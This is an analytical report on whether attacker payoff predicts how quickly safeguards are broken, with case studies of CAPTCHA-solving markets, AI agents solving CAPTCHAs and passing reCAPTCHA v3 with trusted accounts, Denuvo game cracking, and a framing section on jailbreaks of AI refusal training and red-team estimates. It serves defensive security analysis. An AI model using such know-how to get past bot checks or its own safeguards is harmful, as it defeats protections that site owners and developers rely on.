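# Attacker payoff as a predictor of how fast AI safeguards are broken

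## What attacker payoff and time to break mean, and how one could predict the other

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a system in a way its owner forbids. Examples include the distorted letters that keep bots off a website and the copy protection on a PC game. In AI models, the term covers refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down certain requests, and filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Many safeguards fail once enough people try to break them, some within days and some only after years.

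Money could explain the difference. An attacker who stands to make a million dollars from a break can hire help, buy tools and keep trying for months, while one who stands to make fifty dollars will probably give up after an evening. If this pattern holds, the owner of a new safeguard could estimate how long it will last from the reward for breaking it. The estimate would also help AI developers decide, before a release, how much to spend on a red team, meaning people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

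### Payoff, cost to break and time to break

Attacker payoff is what the attacker gains from a successful break, measured in money unless otherwise stated. It can differ greatly from the harm done to others. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, points out that stolen bank passwords sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar, largely because banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Herley also describes how attackers spent several hours taking over the journalist Mat Honan's accounts and wiping his devices, though he suffered no direct financial loss.

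The distinction matters a lot for AI, where the worst misuse might earn the attacker nothing. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) therefore ask two separate questions, first how much time a would-be attacker is willing to spend, and then how much harm would follow if the attempt succeeded.

The cost to break is the least an attacker must expect to spend to obtain a working break. The idea comes from *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002), which defines it as the lowest expected cost "for anyone", so it depends on the most efficient attacker, not the typical one. The paper also showed how rewards could bound this cost. If a tester sells a working break for $5,000, the cost to break is at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought the same break at that price. To find a lower bound, the owner offers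 $5,000 for every new flaw and keeps repairing the reported flaws until the reports stop. At that point, presumably nobody who knows of the offer thinks they can find another flaw for less than $5,000.

Time to break is the calendar time from a safeguard's release to its first working break. It can differ greatly from the hours of effort the break takes. For example, a lock that takes forty hours to pick will last two years if nobody tries to pick it for two years. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) uses the term "protection time" for the time an attacker needs to carry out an attack successfully, counted from when the attacker begins.

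Time to break can be measured to the first break of any kind or to the first one cheap enough to use at scale. Herley calls an attack scalable when its cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked, as with spam or a computer worm. Most attacks are not scalable, and most known weaknesses never become tools for mass attack. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) summarises research which found that attackers on the web were exploiting about 100 of some 50,000 software flaws in public databases. For AI models, the equivalent distinction is between a jailbreak (an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse) that works once and a universal jailbreak that works on most forbidden requests in a whole area. Clymer and colleagues set a demanding standard for a universal jailbreak. It must be a procedure that a program or an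 unskilled person can apply to any question, and it must get the same answer an unrestricted model would give. The first break may come early and do little damage, so a figure for time to break means little unless one knows which kind of break it measures.

### When an attack pays

An attacker who works for money should go ahead when

chance of success × gain > cost of effort + chance of punishment × penalty.

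An attack with a one in five chance of earning $10,000 has an expected gain of $2,000. If the work costs $1,200 and a 5% chance of a penalty equivalent to $10,000 adds $500 in expected cost, the attack is worth $300 to the attacker. If the work cost $1,600 instead, the attack would still be technically possible but no longer worth doing.

The gain has to be averaged over every attempt, including the failures, and the cost has to include finding suitable victims and turning access into cash. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that a scheme can look easy in a single case and still lose money when repeated on a large scale. Their example is guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This will open the occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million dogs costs far more than those accounts are worth.

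*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, by Schechter and Smith, uses this reasoning to work out how high the cost to break needs to be. A firm that compares the cost of breaking into its system only with the value of what it holds can underestimate the security it needs, because when thousands of organisations run the same software, an attacker can spread the cost over many thefts. Schechter had suggested that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, but added in a footnote that this holds only if the attacker cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

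Schechter and Smith's first case is a thief who robs one organisation after another with the same secret flaw. Each theft brings in some expected loot, less the expected penalty. Each also carries a chance that someone will notice the method and the vendor will repair the flaw, which ends the spree. Adding up the expected profit from all future thefts gives a simple result:

value of the flaw = expected profit per theft ÷ chance that each use exposes it.

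Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft has an 80% chance of yielding $10,000 and a 1% chance of a $100,000 penalty. The expected profit is $8,000 minus $1,000, or $7,000. If each use has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, the thief can expect ten uses, so the flaw is worth $70,000. Spending $20,000 to break the system would therefore be a good investment for the thief, even though the system would look safe to a firm with $10,000 at stake. To deter theft, the firm has to raise the cost of breaking the system above $70,000 or lower the value of the flaw. Doubling the chance of exposure to 20% cuts that value to $35,000 without making the system harder to break.

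The other case is a thief who automates the attack and hits many targets at once, before anyone can issue a repair. Each extra target adds to the loot but also to the risk of losing everything. If every target holds $100 and adds a tenth of a percentage point to that risk, the thief does best to stop at about 500 targets, with an even chance of keeping $50,000. The attack is then worth $25,000 on average. Doubling the risk per target would halve that value.

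Both results affect what "payoff" means for an AI safeguard. A universal jailbreak that people reuse until the developer patches it is like the first thief's secret flaw, so its payoff depends partly on how quickly the developer notices it, not only on the target.

Clymer and colleagues apply much the same comparison to AI models, in hours rather than dollars. A developer records how many of a set of harmful requests each red-team member can get answered in a given time. The developer then adds the delays that account bans would cause, and compares the total with a distribution of how long novices would be willing to keep trying. They define a novice as someone with little experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. They also suggest that developers buy jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to a level a novice might pay. The developer is hypothetical, and the estimate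 of how long novices would keep trying is the least certain number because it rests on surveys of expert judgement.

### A simple model

The payoff condition tells us whether a rational attacker will start. It does not tell us how long the break will take. For that, the simplest model divides the work by the rate of work:

T = D/E,

where T is the time to break in weeks, D is the number of hours a break takes, and E is the number of hours that attackers put in each week. If a higher payoff V attracts more effort, so that E grows as V raised to some power e, then

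T is proportional to D/V^e.

The exponent e is an elasticity, the percentage change in effort for each one per cent change in payoff. If e is zero, a larger payoff attracts no extra effort, and if e is one, doubling the payoff doubles the effort and halves the time to break. The section on software flaws reports elasticities of this kind that researchers have measured for bug bounties. The table below uses an invented value of 0.5 and starts from a break that takes 1,000 hours of work and attracts 50 hours a week.

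| Case | D (hours) | E (hours a week) | T (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Payoff doubles | 1,000 | 71 | 14 |
| Payoff doubles, and the owner doubles the difficulty | 2,000 | 71 | 28 |
| Payoff doubles, and the owner raises the difficulty by 41% | 1,414 | 71 | 20 |
| Payoff doubles, but only 10 of the original 50 hours were for money | 1,000 | 54 | 18 |

Doubling the payoff attracts 41% more effort from attackers, which shortens the safeguard's life from 20 weeks to about 14. But owners tend to know when they have something valuable, and if this owner makes the safeguard twice as hard to break, it lasts about 28 weeks despite the extra effort. An outsider who saw only that the more valuable system lasted longer might wrongly conclude that money does not attract attackers.

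More generally, if difficulty grows as V to the power d, then T scales as V to the power d − e. The sign of the correlation depends on whether owners or attackers respond more strongly to value. When they respond equally, as in the fourth row, the correlation is zero.

The model leaves out several things. Money attracts no effort until an attack is profitable, so the smooth curve should have a threshold at its lower end. V should also be the gain over the attacker's next best option. If a less protected AI model will answer the same question, breaking the better protected one is worth very little, however valuable the answer. Attackers can also respond only to value they can see. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that attacks requiring effort for each victim make sense only when value is visible and concentrated in a few people. Finally, hours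 of effort are not interchangeable, because people who all try the same trick duplicate each other's work.

T is also an average, and individual cases will vary widely around it, so a handful of famous cases are not enough to determine e. If the risk of a break is the same every week, a safeguard that lasts 20 weeks on average has roughly a 10% chance of breaking in the first two weeks and a 14% chance of lasting more than 40 weeks.

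### Why a raw correlation misleads

The most serious problem, already shown in the table, is that owners defend valuable targets better. Herley quotes a textbook principle that computer systems deserve protection "to a degree consistent with their value". To the extent that owners follow this advice, payoff and difficulty rise together, so comparing different systems mixes up their effects.

Records of attacks also tend to leave out the systems that held. Suppose ten safeguards went into service a year ago. Four broke, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 weeks, and six are still standing. The average for the four that broke is 12.5 weeks, which is far too short as an estimate for all ten. Together, the ten safeguards spent 362 weeks in service with four breaks, or about one break for every 90 weeks of exposure. The bias could also hide an effect of payoff, because a list of broken systems leaves out the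 low-value ones that nobody attacked.

Including unbroken systems in the data also creates a problem. Herley argues that most assets escape because nobody targets them, not because they are strong. A worthless system with no defences can stay unbroken forever. It belongs in the data, but only alongside some measure of how hard it would have been to break.

Some attackers do not work for money. Schechter and Smith note that business competitors and terrorists benefit from the damage itself, and Allodi and colleagues allow for attackers who want status on hacker forums. In the last row of the table, 40 of the 50 weekly hours come from people with motives other than money. Doubling the payoff shortens the safeguard's life only from 20 weeks to 18, even though those who do care about money respond as strongly as before.

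Time can also affect payoff. In Schechter and Smith's formula, a flaw is worth more the longer it stays hidden. If breaks of one product tend to go unnoticed, their prices will be high for that reason, and an analyst who later compares prices with break times will partly be measuring this reverse effect.

### What timing data look like, and what a fair test needs

Good data on timing are scarce. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of 5,856 security incidents, of which 1,795 involved hacking or malware. Only five of those records included an exact time from the first intrusion to the theft of data: two days, two days, seven days, two weeks and two months. Where the "time to compromise" field was filled in, it repeated the date of the incident. Victims took an average of 198 days to notice in the 150 cases with exact figures, but the times ranged from ten hours to six years, and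 about 72% were below the average. Because of such delays, the date of the first known break may be months after the date of the first break. Any sums of money in the database are the victims' losses, not the attackers' gains.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, is a much better model for a study. Ablon and Bogart obtained private records of more than 200 software flaws and the working attacks built on them. No public repair existed for these flaws when they were discovered, and more than half were still secret. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. One such method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates the share of flaws still secret and under observation that came to light at each point in time. A flaw that was still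 secret at the end counts as having lasted at least that long.

The attacks lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. A constant risk of discovery with the same average life would produce similar quartiles, at about 2.0 and 9.6 years. Building a working attack from a known flaw took a median of 22 days, so skilled labour accounts for very little of the calendar time.

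Ablon and Bogart also looked for traits that predicted whether a flaw would have a long or short life, such as its type and the platform it affected, and found none. They did not test payoff and had only 127 cases, so this result does not count against payoff as a predictor. They also measured the time from when a private group found a flaw to when the public learned of it, which is how long a break stays secret, not how long a system resists attack. Their method would still carry over directly to time to break. They also used Cox regression, which estimates how much a given trait raises or lowers the risk at each moment, and payoff could be added as another trait.

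Allodi and colleagues' model comes closest to the one above. In it, an attacker who already has a working attack must decide when to pay the large one-off cost of building another. Income from the old attack shrinks as users install security updates. The wait for a new attack gets longer as the cost of building it rises and shorter as the revenue per victim rises, which matches the roles of D and V in T = D/V^e. They tested this on about 2.3 million records of paired attacks from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. Attackers were slow to change. When two attacks came 1,000 days apart, both still used the same flaw in about 20% of cases.

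The results are consistent with the theory, but they are only weak evidence about payoff. Allodi and colleagues could not observe what attackers earned, so they used a technical score for the severity of each flaw as a proxy. After controlling for victim type, they found that moving to a more severe flaw was associated with 8% to 19% fewer machines attacked, depending on the estimation method. They interpret this as a sign that attackers who earn more from each machine need fewer machines. Their best ordinary regression explained 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The data also stopped at a fixed date, which cuts off the longest waits.

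A fair test of whether payoff predicts time to break would start from a list of safeguards drawn up at release, so that unbroken ones stay in the sample. It would define a break in advance and record the payoff, ideally as a posted price, before anyone knew the outcome. It would also need an estimate of how much effort attackers made and a separate measure of difficulty, such as the hours a red team of known skill took to break each safeguard. Very few datasets meet even half of these requirements.

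The difficulty problem goes away if the reward changes while the system stays the same. Schechter proposed a similar method for measuring the cost to break, in which the public is offered a small reward for a working break and the reward rises until somebody claims it. The most efficient tester cannot hold out for a much larger sum, because the next most efficient would claim the reward first. But a steadily rising reward makes it hard to isolate the effect of the money, because effort accumulates too. A break in week thirty might be due as much to thirty weeks of effort as to the higher reward. An owner with many similar products could separate the two effects by raising the reward on a randomly chosen subset and leaving the rest unchanged.

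## CAPTCHAs and the market for solving them

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to check that a visitor is a person, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photos that contain a bus. Websites require CAPTCHAs for actions that a program could otherwise perform in bulk, such as opening free email accounts, posting on forums and buying concert tickets. A single free email account is worth almost nothing to a spammer, but ten thousand can be worth having, and the spammer's program must pass a new test for each one. The spammer will pay for correct answers as long as each costs less than the account can earn. Solved CAPTCHAs therefore have a market price, which anyone can look up.

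Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied this market in *Re: CAPTCHAs* by buying solutions and by signing up as workers. They give a rough example of how the price limits abuse, using an earlier study's estimate that pharmaceutical spam brings in about $0.00001 in revenue per message. If a thousand solved CAPTCHAs cost $1, a spammer has to send about 100 messages from a new email account to recover the cost of its CAPTCHA. If the provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money even though the CAPTCHA did not prevent the registration.

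### Software solvers

Attackers can answer a CAPTCHA with software or with hired people. Motoyama and colleagues tested two programs, including Xrumer, a forum-spamming tool they bought for $540. Xrumer 5.0, released in October 2008, could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of four widely used message-board programs. At least two of the four, phpBB and vBulletin, soon changed their CAPTCHAs to defeat it. By mid-2010, Xrumer could solve the standard CAPTCHA of only one major message board. By then its developer had added a link to paid human solvers, which suggests that keeping the software up to date was no longer worthwhile.

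Xrumer mostly did not target the CAPTCHAs of large companies. The second program, reCaptchaOCR, targeted the much more valuable reCAPTCHA service, which many websites shared. A researcher, Wilkins, had written it as a demonstration against an earlier version of the puzzle, and a blog post reported it on 15 December 2009. Motoyama and colleagues got a copy from Wilkins and ran it on 100 puzzles from early 2008 and 100 from late 2009. It solved 30% of the older set and 18% of the newer one, while human solvers got 75–90% right. By 24 January 2010 reCAPTCHA had switched to a new puzzle, and nobody had updated the program to solve it by the time the paper went to press.

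The break was therefore public for at most 40 days before the owner made it useless. It is harder to establish how long the CAPTCHA took to break, because the program may have worked long before the blog post. Wilkins was not trying to make money, so the episode is also weak evidence of how much effort a large payoff attracts. It is better evidence of how quickly the owner of a valuable CAPTCHA can respond.

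Sites can counter a solver more easily when its accuracy is low. Many forums block an internet address after five to seven wrong answers. A widely used solver also lowers the share of correct answers across a site, so the owner can see that something is wrong. Some sites keep a replacement puzzle ready for this situation.

### Hired solvers

A CAPTCHA has to be easy for people, so an attacker can pay people to solve it. The attacker's program sends the puzzle to a solving service, which passes it to a worker and returns the answer within seconds. One service in the 2010 study, DeCaptcher, charged customers $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs and paid its workers $1.

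Motoyama and colleagues sent a CAPTCHA to eight CAPTCHA-solving services every five minutes for up to four and a half months, using puzzles from 25 popular websites and reCAPTCHA. The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Error rates were typically 10% to 20%, and the median answer took 14 seconds. The more expensive services were not reliably better. Antigate, which charged $1, made fewer errors and answered faster than BypassCaptcha, which charged $6.50. Some expensive services had deals with makers of spamming software, who steered customers to them. An independent developer then wrote a plug-in that let users of one such program switch to DeCaptcher, which cut their costs by more than a factor of ten.

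Prices fell because the work needs no training and people can do it anywhere with an internet connection. Advertised pay dropped from up to $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007 to about $1.50 in mid-2008 and $0.75 by 2010, and some workers earned as little as $0.50. Labour was also plentiful. Antigate alone seemed to have at least 400 to 500 people available at once, and the industry could solve about a million CAPTCHAs a day.

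The services also adapted to new puzzles. On 8 December 2009, Microsoft introduced a CAPTCHA called Asirra on one of its sites, which asked visitors to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. DeCaptcher added Asirra to its price list on 17 January 2010, charging $4 per thousand instead of its usual $2. Its workers got 46.5% of these puzzles right and took 39 seconds on average, compared with 17 for ordinary ones.

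### Why a high stake did not produce a lasting software break

The paper works out when it would pay to replace hired workers with software. Suppose a solver costs $10,000 to write and gets 30% of answers right, like reCaptchaOCR on the older puzzles. Labour at $0.50 per thousand costs $0.0005 per correct answer, so

correct answers needed = $10,000 ÷ $0.0005 = 20 million,

attempts needed = 20 million ÷ 0.30 ≈ 67 million.

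Motoyama and colleagues estimate that a CAPTCHA solver costing $10,000 to develop would need "over 65 million" uses before it became cheaper than paying people to solve the CAPTCHAs. The $10,000 is their assumption, but it seems plausible because a developer quoted them $6,500 for a non-exclusive copy of a reCAPTCHA solver.

How hard it is to reach 20 million correct answers depends on how long the puzzle stays the same. If reCAPTCHA changes it after 40 days, the solver has to produce 500,000 correct answers a day, about half of what the entire industry could handle, for a single type of CAPTCHA. The operator of one solving service, whom the paper calls Mr. E, had tried software and called it "a big waste of time" because new solvers stopped working too quickly.

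The value of the account behind the CAPTCHA does not affect this calculation. Even if a stolen or fake account earns $10, software saves the attacker only a twentieth of a cent compared with hiring someone. This is the substitute problem from the simple model, where the payoff that matters is the gain over the attacker's next best option. A more valuable target helps the software developer because attackers will want more solutions, but its owner also has more reason to watch for solvers and change the puzzle. In Schechter and Smith's terms, the break is worth little to whoever holds it because each use of the solver earns very little and adds to the risk of exposure.

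The 2010 evidence therefore supports two different conclusions about how long CAPTCHAs last, depending on what counts as a break. Software that broke the valuable ones was inaccurate and soon stopped working, and software worked best on puzzles whose owners were slow to change them. But an attacker could get through almost any CAPTCHA from the start by paying a fraction of a cent. An analyst who recorded only software breaks would conclude that high-value CAPTCHAs were working well.

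### What attackers buy solutions for

In 2010 workers saw only an image, so researchers had to guess which site it came from. Modern CAPTCHAs also analyse the visitor's behaviour and browser, and to get past them a solving service has to send its workers' software the address of the target page. Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues used this in *C-FRAME* to find out which sites attackers were targeting. They ran four worker accounts on two services, recorded each target and stopped the puzzles from loading so that they never solved one for an attacker. Over 92 days between March and August 2023 they recorded 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 sites.

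Three analysts then sorted the more frequent targets into 34 purposes. The table shows a selection.

| Purpose | Requests | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or automated social media accounts | 276,809 | 16 |
| Game accounts | 30,153 | 25 |
| Downloading pirated content | 24,652 | 70 |
| Abusing free trials and promotions | 11,345 | 23 |
| Email accounts | 9,533 | 8 |
| Copying government records | 7,064 | 79 |
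| Grabbing Amazon delivery shifts | 6,739 | 1 |
| Buying event tickets | 1,632 | 17 |
| Identity fraud | 845 | 11 |
| Payment and gift card fraud | 307 | 10 |

Twitter received about 255,000 requests, or 60% of the total. Most of the demand came from schemes that need huge numbers of accounts, each worth very little (the section after next gives their prices). Frauds that could earn far more per success, such as taking over bank accounts or draining gift cards, made up a tiny share. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to the payoff from each one.

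The timing of the requests is more informative. About 90 requests for a Brazilian ticket seller came on 22 June 2023, when Taylor Swift tickets went on sale. More than 500 for Ticketmaster sites in Europe coincided with the sale of Coldplay tickets that July. Attacks on clothing sites clustered around product releases, and attempts to file false claims in legal settlements came just before the deadlines. Attackers came when there was something to gain, and there is no sign that the CAPTCHA had become easier. Looking at timing avoids some of the problems of comparing different sites, but it shows only that demand appears when there is a payoff, not whether doubling the payoff would double the number of attempts.

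The data have other limitations. One of the two services supplied 89% of the requests, and the data do not include attackers who used their own software. Nguyen and colleagues also could not tell how many attacks eventually succeeded or how much the attackers earned.

### AI solvers in 2025 and 2026

Software eventually beat the distorted letters too, and *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"* (Searles and Tsudik, 2023) reports that automated tools had passed 99% accuracy on them by 2014, thanks to general advances in computer vision and machine learning. Solving CAPTCHAs was a small use of those advances, so the money to be made from it probably had little to do with the break. Searles and Tsudik also had 1,400 people solve 14,000 current CAPTCHAs and compared the results with published attacks. On reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, people were right 81% of the time and software 85%. On those of a rival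 service, hCaptcha, people were right 71–81% of the time and software 98%.

General-purpose AI models can now solve many of these puzzles without special training, but for a long time using them was expensive. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested AI agents on 20 types of CAPTCHA and found that one run through the set could cost as much as $66.40. *COGNITION* (2025) put the cost of a correct answer at under 10 cents for the easier types and ten to a hundred times as much for six hard ones. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that two earlier solvers built on commercial AI models cost $2.40 and $3–$13 per hundred puzzles. That is $24 to $130 per thousand, compared with a few dollars per thousand for a solving service.

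Specialised software avoids most of that cost. Salman and Bicakci combined a small, fast image recogniser with a slower open AI model that handles the images the recogniser classifies with low confidence. Both run on the user's own hardware, so there is no fee per puzzle, and together they correctly identified 85% of a test set of reCAPTCHA images, more than either did alone. The recogniser also learns from the slower model's answers. After ten pictures of taxis, or roughly two puzzles, it recognised 96% of new taxi pictures on average, but it recognised only 48% of boats, which vary much more.

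The 2010 argument depended on the site owner being able to change the puzzle faster than anyone could pay for a new solver. Salman and Bicakci simulated a year in which the owner altered the images every month to defeat the recogniser. The first change cut the recogniser's accuracy from 83% to zero, but it recovered after every round without any human labelling. If that holds on real websites, each new break would take a little computing time instead of thousands of dollars of skilled labour. But the simulated owner kept the same kind of puzzle throughout, and switching to a different kind would be a tougher test. Even very capable models can fail on an unfamiliar puzzle. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relays an account of an advanced Claude model that spent so long trying to find the odd shape out that the puzzle expired.

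Website owners have been moving away from puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores the browsing session for signs of automation without showing the visitor anything. In *Broken Gates* (2026), Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues found v3 on 67% of the roughly 36,000 sites where they detected one of four major bot defences. They also tested seven solving services, making 100 attempts with each service against each type of CAPTCHA it supported. All seven passed every time against the older reCAPTCHA v2, which can show a puzzle. Against v3, their success rates averaged 23% and ranged from zero to 63%, probably because an answer produced on someone else's computer carries little of the history that v3 scores.

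This took away much of the advantage of hired labour, but attackers could still pass by using an established Google account. In the same study, two AI agents failed all 20 attempts against v3 with a newly created account, and passed at least 18 of 20 with one that had a long history of ordinary use. The attacker's main expense may therefore shift from solving puzzles to obtaining trusted accounts.

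### Whether harder or more valuable CAPTCHAs cost more to solve

Solving prices have barely changed since 2010, despite several CAPTCHA redesigns. Nguyen and colleagues found services charging $1–$4 per thousand in 2023, *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) gives the same range, and the seven services that Ousat and colleagues tested charged between $0.10 and $5.

Within that range, harder puzzles cost more. *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) collected the prices of five services. Four advertised human workers, and the fifth, CapSolver, advertised that it used only AI.

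| CAPTCHA type | Four services advertising human workers ($ per thousand) | CapSolver ($ per thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 0.60–1.39 | 0.40 |
| GeeTest (sliders and similar puzzles) | 1.79–2.99 | 0.60 |
| hCaptcha | 1.79–2.99 | 0.60 |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 0.95–2.99 | 0.80 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 1.00–2.99 | 0.80 |
| FunCaptcha (puzzles that need spatial reasoning) | 2.50–3.99 | 2.00 |

FunCaptcha cost roughly three to five times as much as distorted text at every service, and the AI service was the cheapest for every type. List prices can understate difficulty. When Jin and colleagues ordered FunCaptcha solutions for Microsoft's Outlook registration page, three of the five services reported every puzzle as unsolvable. Services may also stop listing a difficult CAPTCHA, which an average of the listed prices would not capture. All five services sold hCaptcha solutions in 2023, but by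 2026 only two of the seven that Ousat and colleagues tested did. Three services, including CapSolver, were in both studies and had stopped selling them. On hCaptcha's hard setting, one of the two remaining sellers succeeded every time and the other 58% of the time.

There is much less evidence that the target's value affects the price. The services generally charge by type of CAPTCHA, so a reCAPTCHA solution costs about the same whether it protects a small forum or a bank. Value could still affect the price indirectly if owners of valuable sites choose harder CAPTCHAs. FunCaptcha, the most expensive type in 2023, protected Twitter and accounted for 84% of the requests that Nguyen and colleagues recorded that year. Its price could reflect that heavy demand or the extra time each puzzle takes. The Asirra case supports the second explanation, since DeCaptcher doubled its price for a puzzle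 that took its workers 2.3 times as long.

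## Copy protection on PC games

Pirates need to break a PC game's copy protection only once, because anyone can then copy the altered version for free, whereas a spammer has to pass a new CAPTCHA for every account. Players call the altered version a crack and its maker a cracker. Games also come closer than CAPTCHAs to the fair test described earlier, because dozens of titles with very different sales have used the same commercial protection, and their release and first-crack dates are usually public.

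### What Denuvo does

The best-known protection is Denuvo Anti-Tamper, which the Austrian company Denuvo, part of Irdeto, sells to game publishers. Online shops such as Steam check that a player has bought a game, and Denuvo makes those checks hard to remove. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes how Denuvo works. The software records details of the player's hardware, limits how many times a copy can be activated, and contacts Denuvo's servers from time to time. It also runs parts of the game inside a virtual machine, or simulated computer, which makes the code hard to read or alter. A cracker has to disable all of this without damaging the game, which has sometimes taken weeks or months for a single title.

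Publishers buy Denuvo mainly to protect the first weeks after release, when a heavily marketed game makes most of its money. According to TechSpot, Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix are among those that remove it some months later. By then the game has made most of its sales, and many customers dislike Denuvo because they think it slows their games down, which the company denies. Removing it may also save money, since some reports describe monthly fees or a charge for each activation.

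### What a crack costs the publisher

In *Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*, William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue games lose when their protection is cracked. He studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Weekly sales figures are rarely public, so he used Steam user reviews and player counts as proxies (Slashdot, *The True Cost of Game Piracy*). The table gives the estimated losses reported in WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) and applies them to an invented game that would have earned $100 million with its protection intact.

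| When the crack appears | Share of total revenue lost | Loss on a $100 million game |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% | $20 million |
| Six weeks after release | 5% | $5 million |
| Twelve weeks after release | Near zero | Near zero |

Twelve weeks of protection is therefore enough to save a publisher nearly all the revenue at stake. A crack on day 100 does little harm, even though it counts as a break.

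Volckmann's revenue estimates depend on the assumption that the timing of cracks is effectively random, so that nothing about a game predicts when its crack will appear. Volckmann could then compare games with early cracks to games that were still protected. If crackers had gone for the best sellers first, the games with early cracks would have had unusually strong sales to begin with, and the comparison would have understated the damage.

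### Whether crackers broke valuable games sooner

Volckmann looked for traits that predict how quickly a game is cracked and found none. According to heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*, more expensive games were not cracked sooner than cheaper ones, and neither were games with better user ratings. TechSpot reports that popularity, genre and gameplay mechanics also made no apparent difference.

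Comparing games protected by Denuvo is more informative than most comparisons between systems, where better defences for valuable targets can hide the effect of payoff. The developers of a $20 game and a $70 game could buy much the same protection from the same supplier. Developers have to build Denuvo into each game, and a large studio may do this more carefully, but the difficulty of breaking the protection still varied much less than it would between, say, a bank and a message board.

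heise reports the result without a margin of error, but a rough calculation shows what 86 games could have revealed. Suppose that crackers eventually broke all of them, and that an analyst compares the dearer half with the cheaper half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true ratio between the two halves' weekly risks of a crack has to be at least

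smallest detectable ratio ≈ exp(5.6 ÷ √number of cracks).

With 86 cracks the ratio is about 1.8. If only 40 of the games had been cracked, it would be 2.4.

Under the simple model, these ratios can be converted into elasticities. If the more expensive games cost twice as much and the elasticity is 0.5, the made-up value from the earlier table, crackers should break them at 1.4 times the rate of the others. The study would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting that difference, even if all 86 games had been cracked. It would be reasonably sure to detect the effect of a twofold price difference only if the elasticity were nearly 0.9 or higher. Popularity gives a better test because it varies far more than price. If the popular half had ten times the audience of the other half, an elasticity of 0.5 would make the rate 3.2 times as high, and the study would almost certainly have detected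 the difference.

So the result is evidence against a strong effect of popularity, but it is fully compatible with a moderate effect of price. The calculation may also overstate how much the data can show. It treats the 86 games as separate trials, but a cracker who works out one version of Denuvo can often use that knowledge on other games. Publishers also pay for Denuvo only when they expect a game to sell, so the data mostly exclude games that nobody would bother to crack.

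TechSpot adds the qualification that the timing looked random as long as piracy groups were interested in a game. Payoff may work mainly by creating that interest. If crackers ignore obscure games and crack the rest in no particular order, a game's value would help predict whether it gets cracked but not how soon.

Some evidence suggests that better games are pirated more. A study by Anders Drachen of Aalborg University tracked about 12.6 million users pirating games over three months in 2010 and 2011, according to PC Gamer. It found a strong correlation between a game's score on Metacritic, a site that averages reviews, and how often people pirated it. Volckmann's study covered different games and a different period, but together the two suggest that a bigger audience for a crack does not necessarily make it arrive sooner.

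How quickly a game was cracked seems to have depended much more on its version of Denuvo than on the game itself. The table is based on a history in Tom's Hardware, which gives approximate dates.

| Period | How long Denuvo held |
|---|---|
| After the 2014 launch | About a month |
| From 2016 | About a year and a half |
| 2017 | Cracks on release day became common again |
| 2018 | Weeks or months for each title |
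| 2019 | Crackers caught up again |
| 2020–2025 | Most games stayed uncracked, and the rest fell long after release |
| Since December 2025 | Often hours, using a new general method |

In October 2017, Schneier on Security's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* noted how briefly the protection was then lasting. A game with the same price and audience could have stayed protected for more than a year in 2016 but only a day in 2017. Differences this large would tend to hide a moderate effect of payoff unless the analyst compared only games with the same version of Denuvo.

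### What the cracker gets

The $20 million in the example above is the publisher's loss, and none of it goes to the cracker. Some people who download a crack would otherwise have bought the game, and they keep the purchase price. The cracker could try to charge for the crack, but the first buyer could pass it on to everyone else. Unlike a secret software flaw, a crack becomes useful to players only when it is public, and by then it has almost no resale value.

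Cracking a game also takes a great deal of skilled work, and the cracker usually has to buy the game first. In a hypothetical case, a cracker who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere and spends 200 hours on a crack gives up $10,000 in earnings. If the crack brings in less than that, it is a bad investment for the cracker, even if it costs the publisher millions.

Cracking games may bring in some money. The most active cracker in 2026, voices38, publishes cryptocurrency addresses in the text files that accompany each release, presumably for donations. Denuvo's lawyers told a court that they had found Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana transactions by voices38, according to *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* (Van der Sar). The filing did not explain how they had linked these to voices38, and there is no public figure for the cracker's income. *Game Industry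 Asks U.S. to Flag Denuvo Cracker ‘voices38’* (Van der Sar) reports that the Entertainment Software Association, which represents large game companies, calls voices38 an essential source for torrent sites and for "repackers", who prepare cracked games for download.

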